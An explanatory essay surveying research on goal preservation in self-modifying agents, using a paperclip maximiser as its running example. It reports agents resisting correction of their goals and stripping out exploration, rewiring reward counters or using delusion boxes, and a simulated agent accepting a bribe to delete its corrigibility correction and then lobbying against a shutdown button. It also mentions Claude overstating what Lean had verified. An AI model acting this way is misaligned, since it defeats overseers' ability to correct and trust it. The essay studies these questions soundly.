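Many philosophers assume that it would be irrational for a paperclip maximiser to give up its goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), for instance, describes how an instrumentally rational paperclip maximiser will by default want to prevent anyone from tampering with its final goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

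Means-rationality is taking suitable means to one's ends, and ends-rationality is choosing those ends for good reasons. The argument for goal preservation can appeal only to means-rationality, because it has to work for any final goal, however pointless. Bostrom, for example, uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He deliberately leaves open whether some goals are irrational in themselves.

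One of their examples is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake when someone presents it to her. On Monday night she abandons this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a friend's cake. She never failed to achieve her goal, because there was no cake on Monday and eating it was no longer her goal on Tuesday. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser could make as many paperclips as possible on Monday, turn itself into a staple maker at midnight and make only staples on Tuesday. It would never fail to achieve a goal it had at the time.

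Southan and colleagues accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. But they claim that means-rationality permits the agent to give the goal up, because it only requires agents to take the means to goals they have. They don't claim that agents will actually give up their goals.

The obvious reply is that the agent makes its decision on Monday, while it still wants paperclips. An agent that melts down its only press on Monday night loses Tuesday's paperclips, but it makes the mistake on Monday, when it destroys something it knows it will need. If changing its goal would mean losing just as many paperclips, it is hard to see why that would be any less of a mistake.

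Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that an agent is normally irrational if it deprives itself of the means to achieve its goal later. But they make an exception when the means it loses is the goal itself. By the time the paperclips fail to appear, the agent no longer wants them, so it never fails to achieve a goal it has at the time.

This answer isn't convincing, because an agent's rationality depends on whether its choice made sense given what it wanted and expected at the time, not on whether it achieves its goal. If lightning destroys the press, the agent fails but has not acted irrationally. If the agent smashes the press for no reason and a stranger happens to deliver a new one, it succeeds despite having acted irrationally. An agent that changes its goal at midnight has chosen fewer paperclips while wanting more of them. The answer would also seem to excuse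 an agent that blew itself up for no reason, since it would have no goals left to fail at.

Southan and colleagues have a stronger case if means-rationality is only about coherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* explains that what someone has reason to do can differ from what is coherent for them to do. Someone who intends to catch an early train, and knows that this requires an alarm, is incoherent if they don't intend to set one. They could fix this by setting the alarm or giving up on the train. So if means-rationality requires only coherence, giving up a goal may always be allowed.

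Philosophers disagree about whether it is irrational to abandon one's ends. Matthias Haase argues that Sergio Tenenbaum's theory of instrumental rationality suggests it is irrational to abandon all particular ends, but Haase raises this as a problem for the theory.

### What the agent would do

A paperclip maximiser will keep its goal whatever the right account of rationality is, and it doesn't need to think that changing the goal would be irrational. By definition, it takes the action that it expects to lead to the most paperclips. If it can make 100 paperclips a day, keeping its goal will give it 200 over Monday and Tuesday, while changing its goal at the end of Monday will give it only 100.

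Southan and colleagues can accept this, because they dispute a claim about rational agents in general, not about particular agents or utility functions. Bostrom and Omohundro use that general claim to predict the behaviour of machines whose goals and designs nobody yet knows. If a machine keeps its goal because of how its designers built it to evaluate the future, it does so because of its design, not because of rationality alone.

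They seem to be right about this. Two agents could both want to make paperclips, and be equally good at working out how, but differ in how they judge a change of goal. One cares about every paperclip that will ever exist, whatever it wants by then, so it will refuse to become a staple maker. The other cares only about never missing a chance to make a paperclip *while it still wants them*, so it will be indifferent to the change, because it misses no such chance either way. We can't infer from a future machine's means-rationality which kind of agent it will be.

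The argument depends heavily on its first premise, that the agent uses its present utility function to judge the whole future. This is true of a paperclip maximiser by definition, but it needs separate support for other machines. For example, one could argue that designers will want machines that can carry out long projects, and that a machine that did nothing to stop its goal from changing halfway through would be bad at this. That seems plausible, but it is an argument about what people are likely to build.

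The timing problem also arises only when an agent changes *its own* goal. A paperclip maximiser that builds a separate staple machine and keeps running will still want paperclips on Tuesday, when the staple machine is using up the wire. It will then be failing at a goal it still has because of something it chose to build. Even if Southan and colleagues are right about self-modification, means-rationality gives the agent a reason to build machines that want paperclips.

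## Under what conditions can goal preservation be proved?

A paperclip maximiser keeps its goal because it judges the whole future by its present utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalises this reasoning and proves that the ability to rewrite itself does not harm an agent if the agent judges the future in this way and foresees how each rewrite would change its behaviour. An agent that lacks either feature can end up with a worthless goal.

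### An agent that can rewrite itself

In the usual model, an agent acts, receives an observation from the world, then acts again. Its *policy* is the rule that picks each action based on everything that has happened so far. The agent's actions affect only the world, so its goal can't change.

In Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent chooses on each turn both what to do in the world and which utility function it will have on the next turn. For example, it might bend wire and either keep valuing paperclips or switch to valuing staples. In another version of the model, it chooses its next policy directly. In both versions, it can make any change to itself on any turn. Real machines would have less power to change themselves, but if an agent this powerful leaves its goal alone, a weaker one should too.

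Each turn earns a score between 0 and 1, and the *discount factor*, γ, sets how much less each turn counts than the one before. If γ is 0.9 and each turn is a day, tomorrow's score counts 90% as much as today's, and the next day's counts 81% as much. A score of 1 every day forever would then add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10.

The function U = N doesn't fit this model, because it has no upper limit and doesn't discount. So suppose the workshop's press can make at most 100 paperclips a day, and the agent scores each day by the share of this maximum it achieves. Poor wire limits the press to 60 a day, so each day scores 0.6.

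### Three ways to value the future

Let u₁ be the agent's present utility function, u₂ the one it chooses today for tomorrow, and so on. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be everything that has happened by the end of the first, second and third days. An agent could then value its options in three ways:

- hedonistic: E[u₂(x₁) + γu₃(x₂) + γ²u₄(x₃) + …]
- ignorant: E[u₁(x₁) + γu₁(x₂) + γ²u₁(x₃) + …]
- realistic: E′[u₁(x₁) + γu₁(x₂) + γ²u₁(x₃) + …]

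E is the average the agent would expect if its present policy kept choosing its actions, however it modified itself. E′ is the average it expects when it accounts for the changed policy choosing its actions after a modification.

Now offer the agent a utility function that returns 1 whatever happens. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and can install such a function by typing a command. If the paperclip maximiser installed one, it would have no reason to do anything in particular, so assume that it finishes today's work and then stops. With γ at 0.9, the options have these values:

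| Way of valuing the future | Keep the goal | Install the always-satisfied function |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 |

The hedonistic agent accepts the always-satisfied function. Everitt and colleagues prove that no policy has a higher hedonistic value than one that installs it straight away, and they note that this holds even if the agent knows how the change will affect its behaviour. The agent accepts because it scores each day by the function it will have by then, which is the same mistake as judging the staple machine by how many staples it makes. Everitt and colleagues warn that in the worst case the agent would then care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, and people might find it hard to stop the agent.

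The ignorant agent judges everything by its present utility function but expects to go on making 60 paperclips a day whatever it does to itself. Everitt and colleagues prove that changing itself does not affect the value it calculates, so it may or may not install the new function. It could also damage itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its own computer. Designers who think of an agent as separate from the world it acts on tend to build this kind of agent.

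The realistic agent refuses, because it can see that its successor would stop making paperclips. The theorem is that if its first policy is the best one by the realistic measure, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its *original* utility function. The proof goes one turn at a time:

1. The agent's first policy is the best available by u₁, by assumption.
2. Suppose that its policy on some later day is still as good as that. It must now choose a policy for the next day.
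3. If a candidate would act worse by u₁ after even one possible observation, choosing it lowers the agent's expected score, because the agent gives every observation some chance of occurring.
4. So it chooses a policy that is as good as the first, and the same reasoning applies the day after.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved the weaker result that at least one of the best policies leaves the agent unchanged. As Everitt and colleagues point out, this is also true of ignorant agents, and it doesn't rule out the accident. Their own theorem covers *all* the best policies of a realistic agent.

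The theorem does permit changes that make no difference. If the agent knew that its always-satisfied successor would still make 60 paperclips a day for ever, it wouldn't mind installing the function. Southan and colleagues deny that a rational agent has to judge the future by its present goal. The proof doesn't help settle this, because it assumes that the agent does so. Everitt and colleagues themselves call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by their original function.

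Like Bostrom's machine, their realistic agent will also resist any correction to its goal. If its designers meant its utility function to change as it learned what people want, it will try to modify itself to stop that learning. If they made it occasionally try something unusual to learn more about the world, it may remove that habit because each experiment lowers its expected score. A paperclip maximiser that did this might never discover a better kind of wire.

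### Which learners meet the conditions

Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, reduce the conditions to three assumptions:

1. The agent has a model of the world, and uses its current utility function to evaluate the futures that the model predicts.
2. It can predict how changing itself would affect its later policy.
3. Its reward function doesn't itself favour self-modification.

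They then name kinds of reinforcement learner that fail to meet each condition. A reinforcement learner is a system that learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward.

*Model-free* learners violate the first assumption. They estimate from experience how much reward an action leads to. They don't predict what the world will be like afterwards, so they have no predicted outcomes to apply a utility function to. A paperclip-making system of this kind might never install the always-satisfied function, because it had never tried it. But if it once did so by accident and its reward rose sharply, nothing in its design would make it treat the change as a loss.

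*Off-policy* learners, which learn about one way of behaving while following another, break the second condition. The standard example is Q-learning, which rates each action as if the system will make the best possible choice at every later step. Much like the ignorant agent, it therefore ignores the possibility that a change to its program will make it choose badly. Ignoring such possibilities can be useful. The review describes designers who build agents that act as if nobody will ever switch them off, so that the agents have no reason to prevent it.

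The third assumption may fail when a system learns its reward function instead of having it from the start. For example, if people reward a system for accepting updates to its goal, it may come to value the updates themselves. A paperclip maximiser meets the assumption because U = N gives no weight to what the agent does to its own program.

### Tampering with the count

Even a realistic agent may tamper with the evidence that its utility function relies on. Suppose a counter beside the press reports each day's output, and the agent's score is the number on the counter divided by 100. This agent would refuse the always-satisfied function, because a successor with that function would have no reason to keep the reading high. But it would willingly rewire the counter to read 100 every day. Its goal would not change, because that goal was always just a high reading. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge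 in a footnote that their theorem doesn't cover this kind of tampering.

Everitt and Hutter's companion paper, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), treats the two problems separately. It distinguishes the *inner reward*, the true score of the world's current state, from the *observed reward*, the score the agent receives. A *self-delusion function* converts the inner reward into the observed reward. For an accurate counter, the function returns the inner reward unchanged, and for the rewired counter it always returns 1. Such tampering is commonly called wireheading, after rats that neglected food to press a lever wired to the pleasure centres of their brains.

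The standard model of tampering, from 2011, is the *delusion box*. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a device between the agent and the rest of the world that changes the agent's observations in any way the agent likes. Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that such a box exists, and r the average reward it expects from honest work. If it tries to use the box, it expects at least P, because the box would give it a reward of 1 every time. If it works honestly, it can expect at most

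P × r + (1 − P) × 1

where the second term generously assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. The first option is better as soon as P is greater than 1/(2 − r). If the agent scores 0.6 a day by making paperclips, it will use the box by the time it is about 71% sure that the box exists. Exploring the world could make it surer than that.

Ring and Orseau find that an agent whose goal depends only on what it observes would use the box too, even if that goal isn't a reward. They present most of their findings as "statements" backed by "arguments" instead of full proofs. They also consider a world that can alter the agent's code. There, an agent that always receives the maximum reward has little to lose except the program that collects it. In a simplified case, it does best by behaving exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its original code. So a machine built to maximise reported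 paperclips might end up rewiring its counter and then protecting it.

Hibbard's solution is to make the utility function depend on the agent's *model* of the world. The agent infers this model from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from it. He compares this with how he thinks about his dogs. When he can't see or hear them, he infers that they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about how they are, whatever he is seeing.

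Hibbard illustrates the idea with an artificial world of three on-off variables that run through a repeating cycle of seven patterns, with a 1% chance of a disruption at each step. The agent can see two of the variables and scores a point each time it matches the third. It can also overwrite what it sees, which amounts to having a delusion box. Hibbard proves that it won't, because it would then be unable to notice disruptions, so it would make worse guesses about the hidden variable and expect a lower score.

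A paperclip maximiser that counts the paperclips in its model of the world would leave the counter alone for a similar reason. It predicts that rewiring the counter would produce no paperclips, and that it would run the press less well without accurate readings. Accurate readings matter to it only because they help it make paperclips. Hibbard notes that in a world without random disruptions, an agent that had learned exactly how the world worked would no longer need its observations.

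Hibbard shows this by examples and has no general proof that such agents never delude themselves. His approach also requires the designers to assume something about the world in advance. The agent starts with a description of what it values and must find something in its learned model that fits the description. If nothing fits the description of a paperclip, the agent fails or keeps looking. The model must also be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair.

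### A weasel and a cat

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) simulates a realistic agent that sometimes fails to keep its utility function. The agent runs a car factory and perfectly predicts events in its small artificial world. It scores 2 for every petrol car and 1 for every electric car. After six steps, people press a button to stop the production of petrol cars, and each new petrol car then scores −2. The agent would otherwise lobby to delay the button, so Holtman adds a correction to its utility function that removes any gain from delay.

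In most of the simulations, the agent protects this function, including the correction. In one, the agent can change how much it values electric cars before the button is pressed. As the theorem predicts, it is indifferent between 0.5 and 1.5, since its successor would build petrol cars either way, but it refuses to set the value at 2 or above, because the successor might build electric cars instead.

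Holtman then adds the Unstoppable Weasel, which scrambles the agent's utility function by chewing the wiring in its computer, and the agent can't prevent it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only the changes that an agent makes to itself.

The Bribal Cat is harder to dismiss. It appears just before the third step and offers the agent some finished petrol cars if the agent will delete the correction from its utility function. The agent turns down four cars but accepts six. Its successor, which no longer has the correction, then lobbies to delay the button. The theorem doesn't apply here because Everitt and colleagues assume that the world doesn't respond to the modification, whereas the Cat rewards the agent for making it. The agent has made no mistake, since by its current utility function six extra cars are worth more than the harm its successor will do.

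Holtman tried to make the agent more stubborn by subtracting 10,000 points for any change to its utility function. It then refused 5,004 cars in exchange for a change but accepted 5,006. A petrol car scores 2, so the penalty only raised the number of cars needed by 5,000. In a more realistic world, a large penalty would also lead an agent to devote a lot of resources to protecting itself from unlikely dangers such as giant meteorites. The agent would also be easy to blackmail. If someone threatened to change its function unless it handed over two cars, complying would lose it 4 points, so it should comply if it thought the threat had more than a 0.04% chance of being carried out.

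*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a formal test of whether an agent has a reason to tamper with its own goal. For each possible change to the goal, the test takes the future value the agent expects if it makes the change, measured by its present goal, and caps it at the value the agent would expect in the same situation with its goal intact. If the cap alters which actions are best, the agent had an incentive to change its goal.

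Another approach is to add metagoals, which are goals about the goal system itself. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) proposes doing this using the Contraction Mapping Theorem. Roughly, if every revision brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed proportion, repeated revisions will converge on a single result. A system designed this way would revise itself step by step until its goals were more or less stable. But a paperclip maximiser with such a metagoal would want something besides paperclips, and might give up some paperclips for stability.

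### Small mistakes that grow

The theorem assumes that the agent always finds the best action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) dropped this assumption but kept the rest of the model. Their *ε-optimiser* is an agent that may not choose the best action, but its expected loss compared with the best it could do is never more than a small amount, ε.

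Suppose the workshop now has good wire, so the press can run at its maximum and the best possible total is 10. Let ε be 0.01, a thousandth of that total, and let γ be 0.9 again. The agent considers a series of successors that will make 100 paperclips a day for 66 days and none after that. Because of discounting, all production from day 67 onwards would be worth less than 0.01 on the first day. The loss is smaller than ε, so an ε-optimiser could choose this series.

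The general rule follows from the same arithmetic. A loss that will matter by some amount on day t counts only γ^(t−1) times as much on the first day, and this must come to no more than ε. So by day t the expected loss can be as large as

ε / γ^(t−1)

up to the most that the agent could possibly lose, which is 1/(1 − γ). In the workshop the limit roughly doubles every week:

| Day | Largest expected loss from that day on | Share of the maximum |
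|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| 21 | 0.08 | 0.8% |
| 41 | 0.68 | 7% |
| 61 | 5.6 | 56% |
| 67 and later | 10 | 100% |

A more patient agent deteriorates more slowly. If γ were 0.99 and the initial error were still a thousandth of the maximum, the limit would not reach 100% until day 689.

Mistaken knowledge does not have this effect. Tětek and colleagues consider agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, wrong beliefs about the world or too low a discount factor. An agent whose utility function misjudges each day by up to 0.01 can lose at most 0.2 of the possible 10, and this limit is the same on day 1,000 as on day 1. If instead its probabilities are off by up to one percentage point, the limit is about 1.65. Such an agent still does what it judges best, so it never adopts a successor that it judges to be worse. A paperclip maximiser with a slightly wrong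 idea of what a paperclip is would keep that idea, and its successors would be no more mistaken than it was.

The contrast depends partly on how the model treats an agent that can't change itself. Tětek and colleagues assume that such an agent stays within ε of the best in every situation it reaches, whereas an agent that can change itself might hand over to a successor that has lost this competence. They calculate only the worst case and don't claim that every imperfect agent will deteriorate so badly. They suggest that an agent able to reason explicitly about its own limitations might be more reluctant to modify itself, but they leave this open.

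Setting ε to zero recovers the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, with a shorter proof. Tětek and colleagues add that the theorem holds only "almost surely", meaning that it could fail in histories to which the agent assigns zero probability. This seems to make no practical difference, since both papers assume that the agent assigns every observation a nonzero probability.

How worrying the decay is depends on why the agent discounts. If it cares less about later paperclips, it has lost almost nothing by its own standards. If its designers cared equally about every day and added the discount only to make the calculations manageable, they could lose nearly everything they wanted. An agent that ran for a fixed time and counted every paperclip equally would avoid this particular problem. Its γ would be 1, so a loss on the last day would count in full on the first, and the same formula would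 keep the expected loss at or below ε.

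## Could the agent be sure that a more capable successor shares its value?

A paperclip maximiser wants its successors to share its value, but it may not know how to build one that does, or how to tell whether it has succeeded. Everitt and colleagues proved their theorem for an agent that foresees how each rewrite will change its behaviour. An agent can't foresee this in any detail if the rewrite makes it much cleverer. *Successor alignment*, a wiki page edited by elifland and niplav, calls this the successor alignment problem, which AIs would have to solve to build more capable AIs aligned to them.

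### Trusting a mind it cannot predict

The people who built Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not predict its moves. If they could have, they would have played as well as it did. But according to Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, they had good reason to believe it was trying to win, because they knew how it searched through possible continuations of a game.

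Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares apply the same idea to self-improving agents in *Vingean Reflection*, a paper that MIRI's *New report* (2015) announces. Their *Vingean principle*, which takes its name from the novelist Vernor Vinge, is that an agent must reason about smarter successors in abstract terms. If it could predict their actions in detail, it would already be as smart as they are. (The principle is weaker for a successor that is only faster. The agent could work out any single decision of such a machine, but by then the machine would have made many more.)

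The paperclip maximiser needs to reach a conclusion about every action its successor might take, without knowing which actions those will be. Fallenstein and Soares argue that the standard expected utility framework doesn't represent this kind of reasoning, so they turn to agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors. They doubt that real agents would ever rely on proofs alone, but think formal proof is the best formal model of abstract reasoning available.

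### The Löbian obstacle

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), a draft paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, describes the main difficulty with proofs. "Tiling" means that a design repeats from one generation to the next, like a tile across a floor.

An agent that acts only on proofs is easier to describe if it has a target to meet instead of a quantity to maximise. Suppose the target is 100 paperclips a day. The agent reasons in a formal theory, T, which is a list of axioms and rules covering arithmetic, wire and presses. It takes an action only if T proves that the action will meet the target. It is considering a successor that uses the same theory and follows the same rule but finds proofs much faster. Its reasoning goes like this:

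1. From the successor's program, the agent can prove that the successor will take an action only if T proves that the action meets the target.
2. It doesn't know which actions those will be, so it can't find the proofs itself.
3. It therefore needs a general principle: if T proves that an action meets the target, then the action really does meet it.
4. The agent accepts only what T proves, so T would have to prove this principle about itself.

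A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out, even though the agent already relies on T for everything. Löb's theorem is that, for any statement S, T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only if T can prove S. It applies to any theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. So if T proved the principle in step 3 for every action, it would also prove that every action meets the target, including melting down the press.

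The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's more famous theorem that a theory of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", and we add "S is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory can now prove that T does not prove S. But if T does not prove S, adding "S is false" to it creates no contradiction, so the enlarged theory has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent. That means "S is false" contradicts T, so T proves S.

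The agent would face this obstacle even if its successor were neither new nor clever. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the agent cannot even affirm that its reasoning *before* the change is sound. If it left its program alone, it still couldn't prove in this way that its own decisions tomorrow will meet the target. An agent with a thousand values would face the same obstacle, since the content of the goal doesn't matter.

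The agent can get past this obstacle by giving its successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be the basic theory, T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ be T₁ plus the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The agent that uses T₀ can't approve any successor. All four know the same amount about wire and presses, so the later ones don't have to be worse at making paperclips, but the number of generations is limited. An agent that started at level one million and rewrote itself every second would reach T₀ in less than twelve days.

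Adding infinitely many levels doesn't solve the problem. An agent could use a theory that lets it trust every numbered theory, and its first successor could then start from any number, however large. But the successor has to start from some particular number, and the number falls with each successor after that.

### Partial remedies

One remedy in *Paradoxes of rational agency* is to forbid the successor to act, so that it only proves theorems for the old agent. If it supplies complete proofs that particular actions meet the target, the old agent can check them line by line, which is usually far easier than finding them. The old agent then doesn't need to trust the successor in general. But this gives up much of the benefit of a successor, because the old agent has to approve every action. A factory around another star would wait years for each answer, and some proofs might be too long for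 the old agent to check.

The paper also suggests letting a self-modifying agent rewrite only some parts of its source code. If the part that approves actions never changes, the agent doesn't have to approve a replacement for it, but it also can't improve that part.

*Working through a small tiling result*, a post from 2025, describes another method, in which the agent proves that there will be *proofs* of the successor's safety rather than proving the safety directly. The agent never has to infer "this is safe" from "there will be a proof that this is safe", which is the inference that Löb's theorem blocks. An outside observer who believes in the theory can make that inference, but the agent can conclude only that there will be a proof. The post's author expects the method to be "brittle".

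Abram Demski, who has worked on tiling for years, wrote in the discussion of his post *Seeking Collaborators* that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach, which relies on proofs. His reason was that results about probabilities seemed strong enough and their solutions looked much less suspicious.

### Trust without proof

An agent that uses probabilities doesn't have to endorse everything its successor will ever conclude. It can think the successor is very likely to be right, and better placed to judge than the agent is. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't prove that agents would then trust their successors. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketch proofs of this kind in *Understanding Trust* (2025).

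Under one definition of trust, an agent at one moment trusts an agent at a later moment if it wouldn't prefer to modify that later agent, given the chance. The agents in this account follow updateless decision theory, in which an agent asks what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in.

In one version of the theory, the agent picks its whole policy at once. If utility depends only on what the agent does, and not on how its program works, then for any plan that involves rewriting itself there is an equally good plan with the same outward behaviour and no rewriting. So the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. (Holtman's Bribal Cat breaks the assumption, because it rewards the agent for changing its program.) Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying. The agent settles everything in one calculation, so there is no later decision for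 it to trust. It also knows in advance what it will do in every situation, which violates the Vingean principle.

In the other version, the agent chooses each action separately when the situation arises. This is more realistic, but the agent may fail to coordinate with itself. For example, someone asks it to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it this is the second round and asks again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it probably presses red in the other round, it will press red in this one. An agent that knew about this weakness would have a reason to rewrite itself.

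The main theorem therefore assumes that such coordination problems don't arise. It also assumes that each self-modification changes the agent's response to just one situation and can't force further modifications. Under these and some other assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, even though it knows only which rule will produce its later actions and not what those actions will be.

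Demski and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their theorem. It requires the agent to know exactly how good its later choice will be, or to overestimate it, before it knows what the choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". The theorem is also about an agent trusting later moments of itself, which share its utility function and decision rule. A paperclip maximiser could use it as a reason to leave its program alone, but would need a further reason to trust a different and cleverer machine.

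*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a later technical note, relaxes some of the assumptions and lets the agent misjudge the value of its later choice by a small amount. At any single decision, a rewrite can then look better than leaving the program alone by at most that amount. Under further conditions, the average error shrinks towards zero as the agent learns. This doesn't rule out the decay that Tětek and colleagues describe, in which small losses grow over many decisions.

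Demski's follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, no longer treats self-modification as a separate kind of action whose effect is certain. He explains in *understanding trust project update* that every action in the new paper has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. In the workshop, even running the press could jolt the computer. He considers the paper an incremental improvement.

In 2026 he turned to *logical induction*, a method for giving probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. For example, a logical inductor that can't yet calculate a distant digit of π learns to give a probability of about 10% that the digit is 7. According to the abstract of the original paper, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, logical inductors also learn to trust their future beliefs more than their present ones, which is close to what the proof-based agent couldn't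 do.

Demski and Anson Berns are trying to extend this to trust between two different inductors, one representing human progress and the other AI progress. *What comes with cheap math?* describes how they produced the results, mostly with Anthropic's model Claude, which checked proofs in the program Lean. Demski hadn't yet read the Lean proofs, and he had already found several big gaps between what Claude claimed and what Lean had verified. He also lists ways the mathematical model is unrealistic, such as leaving out self-fulfilling prophecies. In MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page for people applying to work with him, he writes that there are still "fundamental unknowns" about how one agent can trust another.

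For now, a paperclip maximiser would have no proof that a more capable successor would do what the maximiser wants, and only an incomplete theory of when to trust one without proof. Even if it were right to trust the successor's beliefs, the successor would also have to want paperclips and mean the same thing by the word. How much doubt the maximiser should accept before refusing to build the successor is a separate question.

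### What counts as a paperclip in a new physics?

An agent's *ontology* is its model of what the world contains and how the world behaves. The agent's utility function assigns numbers to states of the world as that model describes them, so if the agent replaces the model with a better one, the function may no longer apply to anything. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. In the paper's example, an agent that knows classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, and its new model may not mention them at all.

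The same could happen to a paperclip maximiser that cares how long each paperclip lasts, as in Arbital's definition. In Newton's physics, time passes at the same rate everywhere, but in Einstein's, a paperclip on a spaceship moving at 87% of the speed of light ages about half as fast as one on the workbench. If a paperclip rusts through after ten years, one on the ship still lasts ten years by its own clock, but about twenty by the clock in the workshop. Leaving aside the fuel, the agent should launch its paperclips into space if workshop time counts, but would gain nothing by doing so if each paperclip's own time counts.

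The agent can't use its old utility function to choose between the two clocks, because in the old physics they always agree. One successor might use workshop time and another might use each paperclip's own time, and both could claim to have kept the goal. Wanting its goal preserved doesn't help the agent decide which of them has preserved it.

De Blanc proposes a way to translate a utility function automatically. The agent looks for a map from states in the new model to states in the old one, and gives each new state the utility of the old state it corresponds to. If a new state corresponds partly to several old ones, the agent takes a weighted average of their utilities. A good map lets each model simulate the other. For example, if the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates that result back, it should get close to what the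 new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict similar observations.

De Blanc tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them step by step, and the table is based on the best result of ten runs. The last column shows the same map applied to a different goal, standing in the second of the four old positions.

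| New position | Corresponding old position | Utility if the goal is the right-hand end | Utility if the goal is the second old position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal survives the change of model, partly because the agent can see when it has reached the end. The goal in the last column survives less well, because the agent now assigns half the value to standing in a place that didn't exist in its old model. A paperclip maximiser might similarly come to assign half the value of a paperclip to objects that its old self would never have thought about.

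De Blanc presents his method as a first attempt. It is ad hoc, covers only models with a finite number of states, and takes too much computation for large ones. It also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and ways of acting, but a successor might well have different ones. Defining the goal by what the agent perceives would avoid the crisis, but he rejects this because the agent could tamper with its sensory input.

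In practice, he suggests, programmers could specify a family of possible models in advance and translate the utility function into each of them before switching the agent on. That would prevent a crisis only if the family included the true physics or something close to it.

Demski also considers this unsolved. He writes in *coherent care* that changes of ontology seem important for formalising trust between humans and AIs, and he hopes that condensation, Sam Eisenstat's recent theory of concepts, will help.

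### Is one value easier to hand on?

A single, simple value may be easier to pass on than the many things people care about. An agent with one value has only one concept to translate into a new theory of physics. It also doesn't need exchange rates between values, and a small error in those rates can redirect all of an agent's resources.

But U = N is short only because N stands for a long definition. Someone has to decide whether a bent paperclip counts, or a plastic one, or one too small to hold paper, and when a length of wire becomes a paperclip. An agent whose language had a single symbol for everything people value could write its utility function just as briefly. Defining "paperclip" is surely easier than defining everything people value, but de Blanc's temperature goal is simpler than either, and it still fails as soon as the physics changes.

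If the goal is explicit code, a simple goal is hardly easier to copy than a complex one. A computer copies a million lines as reliably as one, and can compare the copy with the original bit by bit. But the line that counts paperclips must rely on another part of the program to recognise them. If the successor recognises objects differently, an exact copy of the line can count different things.

Explicit code also makes checking easier. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes that a program should be able to modify itself only if each modification comes with a proof, so that its designers can prove that the whole system keeps certain properties. One such property could be that no modification changes the code for U = N. This proof would be only about the program, so it wouldn't show that the things the program counts are paperclips.

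A trained network may have no such line of code. Its goal, if it has one, could depend on billions of numbers that also store its knowledge and skills. Such an agent can copy itself perfectly by copying all the numbers, but the copy is no more capable than the original. To get a better successor, it has to train the network further or train a new one, and either could change the goal. Experimenters have also found that trained networks can pass traits to one another in unexpected ways. A very capable agent might learn to read its own network well enough to write its goal down as code. It would then have to be sure the description was correct, because even a small error would go into every later copy.

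Having a single value makes this kind of checking harder in one respect, because the agent has to establish that its successor gives no weight to anything else, including things the agent hasn't thought of testing. If the successor's value is written in code, the agent can see that there are no other terms, but in a neural network it would have to search for other values.

The agent could ask the successor what it wants, but *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) suggests that this would be unreliable, at least for current models. The study gave four mainstream language models the same value conflicts in two formats, as multiple-choice questions and as tasks in which the model had to act. The priorities each model showed when acting differed strikingly from those in its answers, which shows that a test in one setting can be a poor guide to a model's priorities in another. The result doesn't show that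 the models wanted one thing and said another, because these priorities are tendencies in particular situations, not final goals.

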